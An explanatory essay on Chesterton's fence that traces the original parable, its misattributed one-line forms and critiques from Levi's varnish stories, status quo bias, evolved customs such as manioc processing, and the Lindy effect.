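# Chesterton's fence: finding out why something exists before removing it

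## What Chesterton wrote and what the principle asks

Chesterton's fence is the rule that nobody should remove something that seems useless until they can say what it was for. The "fence" can be any law, custom, institution or component. People now cite the rule in arguments about legislation, management and marriage, usually without mentioning the essay it comes from.

G. K. Chesterton (1874–1936) was an English journalist, critic and novelist who wrote the Father Brown detective stories. He converted to Catholicism in 1922 (de Nicola Center for Ethics and Culture, *G. K. Chesterton*) and spent much of his later career defending the Church in print.

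### The fence across the road

Chesterton opened "The Drift from Domesticity", an essay in *The Thing* (1929), a collection largely of religious controversy, with a fence or gate across a road. Two people discuss it. Both are reformers, so the story is not a quarrel between change and tradition. The "more modern type" of reformer walks up cheerfully and says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." The other, whom Chesterton thought more intelligent, refuses because the first doesn't see its use, and sends him away to think. Once he can come back and say that he does see the use of the fence, he may be allowed to destroy it.

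Chesterton expected readers to call this a paradox, because people usually treat seeing no use for a thing as a reason to remove it and seeing its use as a reason to keep it. The paradox goes away because a person can know what a thing is for without approving of it. A man can know that a gate is there to make carters pay a toll and still think the toll is a swindle. The second reformer also says only that he "may" allow the demolition. Knowing the use is necessary for removal but not sufficient, so the first reformer could learn it and still lose the argument about whether the fence should go.

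Chesterton defends the rule in the essay's next paragraph, mostly by arguing from probability. He says that the fence "did not grow there", that sleepwalkers did not build it, and that escaped lunatics are very unlikely to have put it up. So some person had a reason for thinking it "would be a good thing for somebody". This conclusion is modest, since the somebody might be the builder alone and the reason might be a poor one. But nobody can judge whether the reason was reasonable before knowing what it was. The argument depends mainly on his next claim, that if something set up by people like ourselves looks entirely meaningless to us, we have very probably overlooked a whole side of the question. Critics dispute this, above all for customs that nobody designed. To reformers who assume that all their fathers were fools, Chesterton replied that folly must then be a hereditary disease, which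 would make the reformers' own judgment suspect too.

Chesterton named three findings that could justify a reformer in removing something: its purposes were bad, they have since become bad, or they are no longer served. A cattle gate on a road where nobody has driven cattle for fifty years would be an example of the third. The list omits a fence that serves a sound purpose but has drawbacks that outweigh it, or that works less well than a cheaper alternative would. Chesterton did not call the list complete, though, and a reformer who concludes that the drawbacks are too great has still met the condition of learning the fence's purpose, since he must know the purpose to weigh the drawbacks against it.

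Chesterton also applied the rule to manners, starting with people who broke conventions knowingly. In his view, Joan of Arc, who wore men's clothes to lead French troops in the fifteenth century, was the sort of person who knew why women wore skirts, and so had the best claim not to wear one. St Francis of Assisi was entitled to give up a merchant's household and live as a beggar because he sympathised with the feast and the fireside he was leaving. Both earned an exemption by understanding the custom, which they left in place for others. Chesterton's comic examples are a duchess who does not see why she shouldn't play leapfrog and a dean who can find no valid canonical reason against standing on his head. He allowed that such customs might rest only on prejudice, but told the pair to wait until they had worked out "what principle or prejudice" they were violating, and then to go ahead with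 his blessing.

### What the parable was for

The essay is about the family household, which Chesterton had been defending for years. In *What's Wrong with the World* (1910), he called the idea that domesticity is dull and tame the worst of the notions that wealth had produced. By 1929 he was complaining that people were drifting away from the home. Few of them said they wanted to abolish it. They were leaving one at a time, out of irritation with a grandmother who talked nonsense or an uncle who was a fool, and none of them asked what the institution was for. He partly blamed Henrik Ibsen, whose heroine Nora, in *A Doll's House*, decides that she is not yet fit to look after her children and responds by getting as far away from them as possible.

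The parable therefore fits the essay rather loosely. The man in the parable says he wants the fence gone, whereas the people in the essay each remove a small part of an institution without having any opinion about it.

Chesterton demanded a reason for the family and then gave several. Novelists and newspapers, he wrote, kept proclaiming the right of the young to disregard their parents, but never asked what then became of the parents' obligation to the young. If the younger Mr Jones owes the elder nothing, he asked, why should the elder feed, clothe and house him for fifteen years? He also argued that parents look after children out of natural affection, without a salary, while a state that took over the work would end up with one harassed official minding a hundred children. He compared replacing parents with officials to a miller who refuses free wind or water and pays men to turn the wheel.

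Chesterton's most unusual argument is that people have more liberty at home than outside it, though many of his contemporaries saw leaving home as an escape into freedom. There are more parents than policemen, politicians or heads of big businesses, so a society divided into households puts more people in charge of something than any large organisation does. A bank clerk who follows orders all day can choose the pictures in his own home. A mother whose son takes a silver thimble can ask whether he did it for fun, for spite or to sell, while a court has to punish a shoplifter by the rule for all shoplifters. The duchess mentioned earlier can leapfrog across the hall of her own castle, but she had better not do it in a hotel ballroom where fifty couples are practising the latest dance.

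Chesterton granted that the family, like most things in the modern state, needed "considerable correction and reconstruction", and he wanted property spread evenly enough that ordinary households could entertain guests. He thought people should decide deliberately whether to preserve, destroy or rebuild the family mansion, instead of letting it fall down brick by brick. Elsewhere in the essay he was less open-minded, calling the household the social structure of mankind, older than all its records, and dismissing every attempt to alter it as "mere talk and tomfoolery". That judgment does not follow from his rule about fences, and a reader can accept either without the other.

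### Who has to go away and think

Strictly, the rule applies to a person whose reason for removing something is "I don't see the use of this". Somebody who says "I know what this is for, and it is cruel" has already done what the rule requires. Eighteenth-century campaigners against the slave trade, for example, had met this requirement because they knew what the trade was for.

One sentence in the essay is broader than this, and broader than Chesterton's argument supports. He wrote that nobody "has any business to destroy a social institution" until he has seen it as a historical one. Taken alone, that would require anyone who wants to abolish an institution to learn some of its history first, whatever their reasons. But his argument treats being puzzled by something that looks meaningless as a sign that the observer has missed something, so it doesn't cover people who aren't puzzled.

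People often make stronger claims in Chesterton's name. His parable and the reasons for it apply as well to a gate put up last spring as to a medieval one, so they do not imply that old things are good (whether long survival is evidence of value is a separate question). He counted purposes "no longer served" among the grounds for demolition, so he did not think every fence still had a use. He did not think change was wrong either, since the wiser man in his story is himself a reformer, who may let the other man destroy the fence once he has thought about its use.

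Even the narrow rule leaves some doubt about what it means to see the use of something. The use could be its original purpose, which is what the people who set it up wanted it to do, or its present function, which is what it does now, intended or not. Suppose an office has visitors sign a book at the front desk. The firm started the book to charge visitors for parking and dropped the charge years ago, but the fire wardens now take it outside during evacuations to check that everybody is out. A new manager who learns only why the firm started the book will throw it away, but one who learns how it is used now will probably keep it, or at least give the wardens another list.

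Chesterton moved between the two ideas without noting the shift. "See the use of it", in the exchange at the fence, seems to refer to present function. When he gave his reasons, he turned to original purpose, writing about how the thing arose and what purposes "it was supposed to serve". To find that something no longer serves its purpose, one has to learn that purpose from its history and then check whether the thing still achieves it. This test would not protect the visitors' book from removal, because the book has outlived its original purpose even though it is useful.

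### Two passages from *Orthodoxy*

Two passages in Chesterton's 1908 book *Orthodoxy* resemble the fence passage and are easily confused with it. In one, he described tradition as giving votes to "the most obscure of all classes, our ancestors", and called it the democracy of the dead. He thought that democrats, who object to disqualifying a man by the accident of his birth, should object equally to disqualifying him by the accident of his death.

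The argument for giving the dead a vote differs from the one about the fence. A vote still counts after the living find out what the voter wanted, whereas the fence argument depends on the reformer's ignorance and restrains him less once he learns the fence's purpose. Someone could think the dead deserve no say and still want to know why they put a gate across the road. Neither argument rules out change, since the living can outvote the dead and the informed reformer may be allowed to demolish the fence.

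In the other passage, Chesterton attacked conservatism, or one version of it. He argued that conservatives are wrong to suppose that leaving things alone keeps them as they are, because it leaves them to a torrent of change. A white post that nobody touches soon turns black, and anyone who particularly wants it white must be "always painting it again", which he described as always having a revolution. Applied to the fence, this means that leaving it up is not enough to preserve it. Its keepers also have a reason to learn its purpose, just as someone repainting the post has to know that it should be white. Twenty-one years later, Chesterton made much the same point with a family mansion that falls down brick by brick because nobody remembers the object of bricklaying.

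### The one-line version

Many people know the fence from one sentence: "Don't ever take a fence down until you know why it was put up." QuoteWise, an online collection of quotations, attributes that wording to the American poet Robert Frost on one page and almost the same words to Chesterton on another.

John F. Kennedy played a part in both attributions. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down*, a reply to a reader who half remembered the line, reports that *Bartlett's Familiar Quotations* traces it to a 1945 notebook in which Kennedy attributed it to Chesterton. The Society has a low opinion of Bartlett's on Chesterton and points the reader to the passage in *The Thing* as the real source. The line looks like a summary of that passage, by Kennedy or by someone he had read or heard.

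Seventeen years later Kennedy used the line in public and credited it to Robert Frost instead. At the Economic Club of New York on 14 December 1962, a questioner asked why the United States did not send its foreign aid through private firms, with credit guarantees, instead of making government gifts that rarely helped American exports. In the transcript published by The American Presidency Project, Kennedy cited "Mr. Robert Frost's motto", that one should learn the reason for a fence before removing it. He then gave the reason for the existing aid, saying that about $2 billion a year in loans was sustaining countries, including South Korea and Vietnam, that he expected would otherwise collapse or pass into the Communist bloc.

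Frost had recited a poem at Kennedy's inauguration, and the speaker of his "Mending Wall" (1914) says that before building a wall he would ask what he was walling in or walling out. That may be how Frost's name became attached to the motto, although Chesterton's question was for someone who wants to remove a fence, not build one.

The exchange in New York also shows that the one-line version is much wider than Chesterton's, since it covers anybody who wants to take down any fence, for any reason. Chesterton's second reformer answers only people who see no use in a thing. The questioner objected that foreign aid did little for exports, not that it seemed useless, so the reformer would have had no reply.

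Some modern statements of the principle are broader still, because they cover any change, not only removal. Wikipedia's essay on Chesterton's fence, which is advice and not site policy, tells editors not to change something until they understand why it is the way it is. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, has worded its entry on Chesterton's fence in two ways, one about getting rid of institutions and norms and the other about making reforms of any kind. Under the broader wording, a person who only wants to add a second gate, or rehang the first, would also need to find out why the existing arrangement is there.

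The setting has changed too. Miller's Book Review's *G.K. Chesterton* quotes the economist Russ Roberts, who describes "a fence in the middle of nowhere" and applies the idea to choosing whom to marry. It also quotes the website Farnam Street, which offers the idea as guidance for managers tempted to scrap the organisation chart. A fence in the middle of nowhere inconveniences almost nobody while somebody looks into its history, but Chesterton's was across a road, where it would get in people's way.

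## Whether a forgotten purpose is a reason to keep something

Since the fence gets in people's way for as long as it stands, Chesterton needed an argument for leaving it up while the reformer goes away to think, and his essay contains most of one:

1. Somebody built the fence for a reason.
2. If it looks pointless to you, you have probably missed something.
3. You cannot judge a reason that you do not know.

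So, he concluded, leave the fence alone until you know the reason.

Being unable to judge an unknown reason doesn't by itself mean that we should keep the thing. *Never tear down a fence until you know why it was erected*, an online note, grants that nobody can judge an unknown reason, then imagines a road that an elderly woman painted pink only because she liked the colour. She asked nobody first and died without explaining it, so nobody will ever learn why the road is pink. If a forgotten purpose were enough reason to keep something, the people she left behind would have to keep the road pink forever.

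Chesterton's argument depends on an unstated fourth premise, that waiting does less harm than a mistaken removal would. This is plausible for a wall that may be holding back a hillside, but much less plausible for pink paint, where the waiting never ends and a mistake would hurt hardly anyone.

### Three recipes from the varnish trade

In one chapter of *The Periodic Table* (1975), by the Italian writer and industrial chemist Primo Levi, a group of varnish makers at dinner swap stories about steps in old recipes that everyone followed but no one could explain. *Chesterton's Fence vs The Onion in the Varnish* (Burget, 2022), a LessWrong post, pairs one of these stories with Chesterton's passage. In the comments, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern posted a long extract containing the others.

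Levi describes a varnish recipe, in a book from about 1942, that called for adding two slices of onion to linseed oil near the end of boiling but gave no reason. In 1949 he mentioned this to his predecessor, who was over seventy and had made varnish for fifty years. He explained that nobody used thermometers when he was young, so he would dip a slice of onion into the oil on a skewer, and when it began to fry, the oil was ready. Later varnish makers kept adding onion even though they had thermometers.

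Another guest, Cometto, described a more expensive habit. Varnish makers once used Congo copal, a fossil resin that dissolves in oil only after intense heating, and they judged it ready when it had lost 16 percent of its weight in smoke and vapour. Around 1940, synthetic resins that dissolved in oil without this heating began to replace copal. One factory substituted a synthetic resin for the copal in its old formula and kept burning away 16 percent of it until 1953.

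The last story came from Bruni, who had worked from 1955 to 1965 at a factory that had once employed Levi. Bruni found ammonium chloride in the formula for an anti-rust paint, although that salt is more likely to corrode iron than protect it. He left it in after his superiors and the department's veterans told him that it had always been there, that it must have some use, and that a newcomer had a nerve to ask.

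Levi knew the answer because he had added the salt himself. In the 1940s he had investigated a stockpile of ruined paint and traced the problem to a dirty instruction sheet, on which "2 or 3 drops" of a testing chemical had come to look like "23 drops". The faulty test had let through shipments of chromate that were too alkaline and made the paint thicken. The salt, ammonium chloride, restored the ruined paint, and the factory added it to the formula as a precaution while it used up the bad chromate. Then Levi left, the bad chromate disappeared from the market and his report was lost, but the salt stayed in the formula, where it was "completely useless and probably a bit harmful".

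The stories all support Chesterton's claim that somebody had a reason. They fit less well with his claim that a puzzled person has missed something. Levi and Bruni had each missed a piece of history, but neither had missed a benefit that the ingredient still gave the varnish or paint. Only a missed benefit is a reason to keep a thing. Three stories can't show how often puzzled people overlook one, though, and these are dinner-table stories, which people are more likely to tell when an odd ingredient turns out to be absurd than when it turns out to work.

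The salt also had a use for a while. If Bruni had arrived while the bad chromate was still in the storeroom, he would have been just as puzzled, and removing the salt would have spoiled the paint. So he could not tell from his puzzlement whether the salt was still needed.

### Whether Levi refutes Chesterton

Gwern reads the chapter as evidence against Chesterton. Leftover steps waste material, as the burnt resin shows, and they hinder improvements, since someone who adds the onion from habit is less likely to buy a thermometer. Gwern favours investigating such oddities and recording the results, which can be very useful, as it was when Levi rescued the stockpile. But if no explanation turns up, Gwern would remove the ingredient and learn from what happens. Gwern concludes that the onion was as foolish as it looked, and that our fathers were no wiser than we are and often knew less chemistry.

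Brendan Long, another commenter, replied that Levi found out why the onion was there before he stopped using it, which is all that Chesterton required. Burget similarly concluded that throwing in the onion without understanding why is as bad as tearing down the fence without understanding why it is there.

This reply works for the onion, whose purpose Levi learned in one conversation, but it doesn't help Bruni. He did what Chesterton's wiser reformer recommends and asked everybody who might know, but the one man who could have told him had left. If Bruni's factory followed the rule strictly, it would add the salt forever. His seniors defended the salt, but they weren't following Chesterton's advice, because they discouraged anyone from finding out what it did.

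Their poor defence did not prove that the salt was useless, even though it was. Katja Grace, writing on LessWrong in 2015, warned against the habit of asking people why they protect some inexplicable fence, hearing no good reason and promptly knocking it down. You ask your mother why table manners matter, she says that they just do, and you stop bothering with them. But people copy most of their behaviour from other people, and they can do useful things without being able to explain them. Sometimes a person who did understand the habit designed it for others to use, as with cognitive behavioural therapy. (Habits that nobody designed raise a separate question.)

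If nobody can say what something is for, that is some evidence that it is useless. If a gate were keeping cattle off a road, somebody in the village would probably have noticed the cattle, so a gate that nobody there can explain is likely to be useless. The inference is weaker for things that work by prevention. A good lock turns a burglar away without the owner knowing he came, so it looks unnecessary. Levi's salt could look unnecessary too while the bad chromate lasted, because the only result was ordinary-looking paint.

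### Finding the purpose is sometimes not enough, and sometimes not needed

A reformer who learns why somebody built a fence may still be wrong to remove it. Jeff Kaufman described such a case in *Accidentally Load Bearing* (2023). While rebuilding a bathroom, he found a vertical stud in his way. He could easily tell that it was part of the wall of a closet he no longer needed, so by the usual reading of Chesterton he was free to take it out. But because of other, ill-conceived changes to the house, the stud was helping to hold up the second floor.

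Kaufman worries that learning the original purpose leads people to think only the builders' intentions matter. He has met the same problem in complex computer systems. The design documents and the history of changes explain why a programmer wrote a component, but they may omit what other parts of the system have since come to need from it. Somebody has to look at what the component does now to find that out.

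Programmers can also check whether a file is still in use without learning why it was written. They copy the code, delete a file that looks unused from the copy, rebuild the program and run its automatic tests. If everything passes, nothing that the tests cover depends on the file, whatever its original purpose. This is a trial removal, which means taking something away reversibly to see what breaks.

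One objection, raised on LessWrong, is that the knowledge has only moved into the tests. Somebody once had to decide what the program must do and write a test for it, and people forget the reasons for tests too. One programmer recalled removing failed tests he had written a couple of years earlier, though he didn't quite remember what they were for. Much software also has poor tests. But the method isn't limited to software. Biologists delete a gene in rats and watch what happens. JBlack, a commenter on Burget's post, pointed out that a varnish maker could leave out the onion and test whether the new varnish was as good as the old.

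Kaufman's stud shows when not to try this, since the thing that breaks may be the second floor.

### What waiting costs

Adam Zerner, also commenting on Burget's post, distinguished the decision to remove the fence from the decision to investigate it, which the parable combines. There are far more puzzling things than hours to look into them, so he thought the answer to "should we investigate?" had to be no in most cases. Whether he is right in a given case depends on the downsides of investigating and of not investigating.

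Suppose a fence costs 200 to keep, counting repairs and detours, and has a 10 percent chance of being useful, in which case it prevents a loss of 1,000. An inquiry would settle whether the fence is useful. A trial removal would cost nothing if the fence is useless, but if it is useful, the removal would do 100 of damage before people notice and put the fence back.

| Choice | Cost if the fence is useless (90%) | Cost if it is useful (10%) | Average cost |
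|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it without asking | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Remove it without asking | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Inquire for 30, then decide | 30 | 230 | 50 |
| Inquire for 150, then decide | 150 | 350 | 170 |
| Trial removal | 0 | 300 | 30 |

With these figures, an inquiry is worth making only if it costs less than 80. The cheap inquiry is therefore better than removing the fence blindly, as Chesterton would have hoped, but the expensive one is worse. Keeping the fence without asking why it is there is the worst choice in the table, although people often do this when someone cites Chesterton to them.

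The best choice changes with the numbers. If the possible loss were 10,000, blind removal would cost 1,000 on average, and even the expensive inquiry, at 150, would be worth making. If the loss stayed at 1,000 but the chance that the fence was useful rose to 50 percent, blind removal would cost 500 on average, and choosing the expensive inquiry would bring the average total to 250. Unless a cheap inquiry or a trial was possible, it would then be best to leave the fence up without investigating. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *A stronger case for Chesterton's fence can be made for older over recent innovations* took the point of the parable to be that not knowing the reason for a thing is a reason to keep it. In this example, with a loss of 1,000, keeping the fence is better than removing it blindly only if it has more than a 20 percent chance of being useful. Much therefore depends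 on how often people who are puzzled by a thing have missed its benefit, which Chesterton asserted but did not show.

Trial removal looks best in the table because the damage is small, appears quickly and stops when the fence goes back. It works less well for a bank that protects a village from a flood that comes about once in fifty years. If the villagers remove the bank for a year, they will most likely see no flood and conclude that they never needed it. Levi's salt would have posed the same problem, since a trial batch made without it but with good chromate would have come out well even with bad chromate still in the storeroom. And where the damage is permanent, as when a species dies out, nobody can undo it.

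### Checking for a bias towards the present

People who weigh these costs may also be biased towards what they already have. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord examined this bias in arguments over using genetic engineering to raise human intelligence. *The Reversal Test* (2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

Their evidence includes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose what they had and 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 percent chose what they had and 5.8 percent chose the other group's better service at the higher price. It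 is hard to believe that each group happened to receive the service it liked best, though some customers may have adapted to their supply, for instance by buying candles.

Bostrom and Ord's remedy applies to anything that can go up or down. When someone thinks an increase would be bad, the remedy is to ask whether a decrease would be bad too. Someone who says yes is claiming that the present level is better than any nearby level. Few levels are like that, so the person needs to explain why the present one would be. Without an explanation, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

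Bruni could have tried this test on his seniors, who refused to consider using less ammonium chloride in the paint. If they would also have opposed using more, they needed some reason to think that the existing dose was right, and they had none. The test is weaker against a dose that a chemist has recently chosen by experiment, because then it would be no coincidence if the present level were right.

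Bostrom and Ord accept that a person can sometimes meet the challenge. One way is to point to the cost of switching. They write that few people doubt metric units are better than American ones, but the switch might cost the United States more than it gained. Another way is to point to risk. If a change offers little and might do great harm, it can be sensible to keep the current level even if it is probably not the best. This is Chesterton's unstated premise again, and it is a good reason when the numbers support it. Bostrom and Ord add that a change with unknown effects may also turn out better than anyone expected.

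To separate the drawbacks of changing from mere attachment to the present, Bostrom and Ord imagine a poison in the water supply that slightly dulls everybody's mind, and a gene therapy that people take to make up for it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and people will become cleverer than they ever were unless somebody stops it. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord therefore argue that people who accept the therapy in this story should not object to the same gain in intelligence where there was never any poison.

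A rougher version works for a fence. If a storm flattened it, would the people who now defend it pay to rebuild it without knowing what it was for? Those who would not may have objected only to the trouble of demolishing it, or may have been used to having it there.

### Removing fences as an established practice

People sometimes want to put back a fence that others deliberately removed. In *Chesterton's Missing Fence*, an essay that the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) carried, Jason Crawford argued that they should first learn what problems the fence caused, because somebody tore it down for a reason. Chesterton's argument does seem to cover this case. If so, it restrains people who want to return to the past as much as people who want to leave it. The argument is weaker when the thing was never there. A programmer commenting on the essay noted that earlier programmers may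 have left out a feature because they saw a danger in it or because they never thought of it, and that their successors often can't tell which.

Stuart Armstrong had gone further in a short 2016 LessWrong post about what he called the "meta-fence". He argued that modern democracies with market economies and large governments are always taking down fences, and that this habit is itself well established and has a decent record. By Chesterton's reasoning, then, nobody should interfere with it much until they fully understand it.

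When readers asked for the track record, Armstrong cited the founding of Britain's National Health Service, laws on clean air and water, minimum standards for child workers, and the extension of the vote. In each case, he said, reformers defied precedent while opponents warned that they would destroy prosperity. He thought the health service was an especially good example because it basically worked out even though most predictions on both sides were badly wrong (some people expected it to reduce total spending on medicine). He admitted that this was an informal impression, not a measurement.

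One reader objected that these removals were not blind, because both sides had argued over all of them at length and opponents had explained what the old arrangement was for and why it should stay. Britain took nearly a century to extend the vote, from the Reform Act of 1832 to equal voting rights for women in 1928. Another reader compared Armstrong to someone who concludes that the millennium computer bug was never a danger because the year 2000 arrived quietly, when programmers had prevented the trouble by worrying about it beforehand. Armstrong replied that a better comparison was putting a price on sulphur dioxide pollution, a policy that people had also expected to cause great problems but that caused no large ones because firms and markets adapted.

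The objection about the vote seems right, and it limits what Armstrong's examples can prove. They are evidence for removing fences after a public argument, in which the people who want to keep a fence have a strong incentive to find out what it does and tell everyone. A reformer can then leave much of the thinking to his opponents. The examples are little help in judging a manager who cancels a procedure without telling the staff who rely on it.

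Armstrong also suggested that the record might be good because useful fences tend to have more defenders than useless ones, so the fences that are easily removed are mostly those people can do without. He conceded that this reasoning is less reassuring about major fences that nobody has yet touched.

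## Whether long survival is evidence of value

Chesterton's argument relies on the fact that someone built the fence for a reason. But many customs, such as the handshake, developed without anyone designing them, so a reformer can't find out what their inventors intended. People who defend such customs need another argument, and they usually say that anything that has lasted so long must be doing some good.

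### Practices that nobody designed

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, connected this argument with Chesterton in two book reviews. In his review of *Seeing Like a State*, by the political scientist James Scott, Alexander described the book as what Chesterton might have written if he had been an economic historian. The book starts with forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia, where reformers cleared mixed forests and planted evenly spaced rows of Norway spruce, the tree that yielded timber fastest. The new forests could not support the game and medicinal herbs nearby villages depended on. Disease and fire spread easily among the identical trees, and the soil deteriorated, so after a generation the spruces grew stunted.

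Nobody had planted the old undergrowth for a purpose, so a forester would have learned nothing by looking for its original purpose. He needed to know what it did now, which was feed the villagers and the soil.

Alexander was unsure how widely the lesson applied. By James Scott's own account, the old unplanned cities were full of cholera, and modern timber farms do well. Japan changed almost everything at once in the nineteenth-century Meiji Restoration, with great success. Alexander also noticed a "sleight of hand" in moving from the claim that farmers learn to farm well to the claim that societies arrive at good norms. A farmer sees his harvest every year, but nobody can see the effects of a marriage custom that quickly.

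Slate Star Codex's 2019 review of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* describes a practice whose results take a long time to appear. Manioc, or cassava, is a root crop whose bitter varieties contain enough cyanide to poison people slowly. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

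Boiling bitter cassava, even without the other processing steps, removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness. A mother who tried dropping those steps would see no harm and gain hours to spend with her children, but her family would fall ill years or decades later. Her trial would have misled her. Asking her elders would not have helped much either. Because the method works, they have rarely seen anyone poisoned, and Henrich thinks people who learn it cannot easily work out what each step does.

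Henrich's evidence that the method is hard to reinvent comes from Africa. The Portuguese brought manioc there in the early seventeenth century but not the method of processing it, and centuries later many Africans still suffer from cyanide poisoning. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, a study in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, describes konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis of the legs, and reports that even children without konzo do worse on cognitive tests if they live where it is common.

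Selection could have produced the Tukanoan method without anybody understanding it. Suppose some families happen to wash their manioc for longer, or leave it overnight. They take in less cyanide, stay healthier and raise more children. Neighbours who notice only that these families are thriving copy what they do. Children learn the whole routine, including the tedious parts, because they can't tell which parts matter. After many generations, most families use a method that works. The result is an evolved practice, a custom that spread because the groups that kept it did well, whether or not anyone understood why.

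Groups can compete in the same way. A passage from Henrich in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy* (2019) describes the New Guinea Highlands, where people exchange pigs to make alliances, repay debts and obtain wives. Groups that are good at raising pigs attract newcomers and have more children, so they can take over more territory and spread their way of raising pigs.

Copying also preserves useless habits, so an evolved practice can contain useless steps, like the onion in the varnish. In another of Henrich's examples, someone who wants to play like a basketball star can't tell whether the star succeeds because of practice, prayer before games or a taste for carrots, and so may copy all three.

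### When the stated reason is wrong

Evolved practices create a further difficulty for Chesterton, because people may give false reasons for them. The Naskapi of Labrador decided where to hunt caribou by heating a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and reading the cracks as a map. A reformer who asked about this would learn its stated purpose, see that burnt bones can't locate caribou, and conclude that he had met Chesterton's condition for abolishing it. Henrich suggests that the cracks were useful because they were random. Caribou learn to avoid places where hunters return after succeeding, and following the cracks kept the Naskapi from favoring those places.

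This explanation is ingenious, but somebody could invent one for almost any ritual. In *tradition is smarter than you are*, on The Scholar's Stage, Tanner Greer also connects Chesterton with Henrich and James Scott. He concedes that many customs may have accumulated at random and that "we have no way to tell" which ones are useful.

That seems too pessimistic, because where a custom is found can be a clue to whether it is useful. Kantu farmers in Borneo choose their plots by watching birds, which Henrich thinks scatters the plots and so limits flood damage. The custom has spread since rice arrived in the seventeenth century, but it is missing or weak among foragers and among farmers who irrigate their fields, who would gain less from it. If the custom were useless, there would be no reason to expect that pattern.

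Benjamin Ross Hoffman, posting on LessWrong as Benquo, criticised the manioc story in *Reason isn't magic* (2019). He objected that nobody had compared the illness in Africa with the labour that people saved, or with the number who would have starved without an easy crop. He also argued that Henrich had picked a case in which reasoning was bound to do badly, and had compared perhaps a day's thought with centuries of trial and error. The first objection is hard to answer without figures, though a quarter of every day is certainly a large saving.

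The growers also probably understood more than the story allows. *Edible flora in pre-Columbian Caribbean coprolites* reports that European chroniclers in the Antilles described people grating bitter manioc and squeezing the pulp to extract the toxic liquid. If those people knew the liquid was poisonous, they knew the purpose of squeezing, the main step, and a visitor could have learned it by asking. They might still have been unable to explain why the other steps took so long.

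In Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander recommended trying to understand traditions before discarding them, testing changes in small areas first, and then improving whatever seems obsolete. He did not tell people to obey tradition, and like Armstrong, he counted questioning traditions as a successful tradition itself.

Selection also needs time and fairly steady conditions. Greer points out that societies now pass from large families and early deaths to small families and long lives in stages of only two or three generations each. A custom may no longer suit people two generations later, and conditions will have changed again by the time a better one could evolve.

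### The Lindy effect

A more general argument from survival rests only on a custom's age, not on how it arose. Under the Lindy effect, the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, traces the name to a 1964 article by Albert Goldman about the comedians who gathered at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen, and how long their careers would last. In 1982 the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned this into "Lindy's Law", writing that however much work a person has produced, they will on average produce the same amount again.

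Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, extended the idea in *Antifragile* (2012) to everything that has no natural limit on its lifespan, such as books and technologies. A book that has been in print for forty years can expect forty more, he wrote, and if it survives another decade it can expect fifty. (He also wrote that each year of survival "doubles" the remaining life expectancy, which contradicts his own example.)

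Suppose the chance that a custom lasts beyond age *t* is proportional to *t*^(−*a*), where *a* is greater than 1. A custom that has reached age *t* then has a chance of (*t*/*s*)^*a* of reaching a later age *s*. Adding up those chances over all later ages gives an expected remaining life of *t*/(*a* − 1). If *a* = 2, the expected remaining life is 100 years for a 100-year-old custom and 10 years for a 10-year-old one.

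These are averages, and a few extremely durable customs pull them up. With *a* = 2, the 100-year-old custom has one chance in four of reaching 200, and an even chance of disappearing within about 41 years. Ord notes that people who say remaining life equals age need to specify whether they mean the average or the median, because both cannot be true. The median remaining life equals the age when *a* = 1, and the average is then infinite.

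The formula implies that the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a surviving thing ends, falls with age. With *a* = 2, it is 20 percent a year at age 10 and 2 percent at age 100. If the hazard rate were constant and known, age would not help predict how much longer something will last. A custom with a known 2 percent chance of ending each year will last about 50 more years on average, whether it is a week old or 2,000 years old.

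Ord's main result is that the effect returns when the rate is constant but unknown. In a group of 1,000 new customs, half might be fragile, with a 10 percent chance of ending each year, and half sturdy, with a 1 percent chance. If nobody can tell them apart, a custom picked at random has a 5.5 percent chance of ending in its first year. After 50 years, about 3 fragile customs and 303 sturdy ones are left, so a survivor picked at random has about a 1.1 percent chance of ending in the next year. The chance is lower because a survivor is probably one of the sturdy customs, not because any custom became sturdier with age.

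Ord shows that if every failure rate from zero up to some maximum is equally likely, the chance of surviving to age *t* eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*, so the median remaining life approaches the present age. This effect can appear even if each thing becomes more likely to fail as it ages, provided the risk does not rise too fast. It disappears when the risk rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age.

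Taleb took a long life as a sign that a thing was "aging in reverse" and that its robustness was proportional to its age. Ord's account weakens this interpretation because it allows an old custom to decay every year and still have a longer expected future than a new one, which is more likely to belong to a fragile kind.

Other information can easily outweigh age. The astrophysicist Richard Gott has a related rule, which gives a 95 percent chance that a thing will last between 1/39 of its present age and 39 times that age. He tried it on the 44 Broadway plays running when his paper appeared, and by 2016, 42 had closed, all within the range. But the range is so wide that it allows a play that has run for a year to close in nine days or in 39 years. A critique of the rule, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argues that a forecast should also use whatever is known about how long such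 things usually last. If the theatre's lease is known to end in March, that is better evidence of when the play will close than the play's age.

Even a custom's age can be hard to establish, because it depends on what counts as the custom. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a LessWrong post about the wooden carts that people once rolled down to the beach, includes the question "How do you define the thing?" Someone who counts changing clothes at the beach as the custom will consider it older, and so expect it to last longer, than someone who counts only the carts.

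### Lasting because it is good

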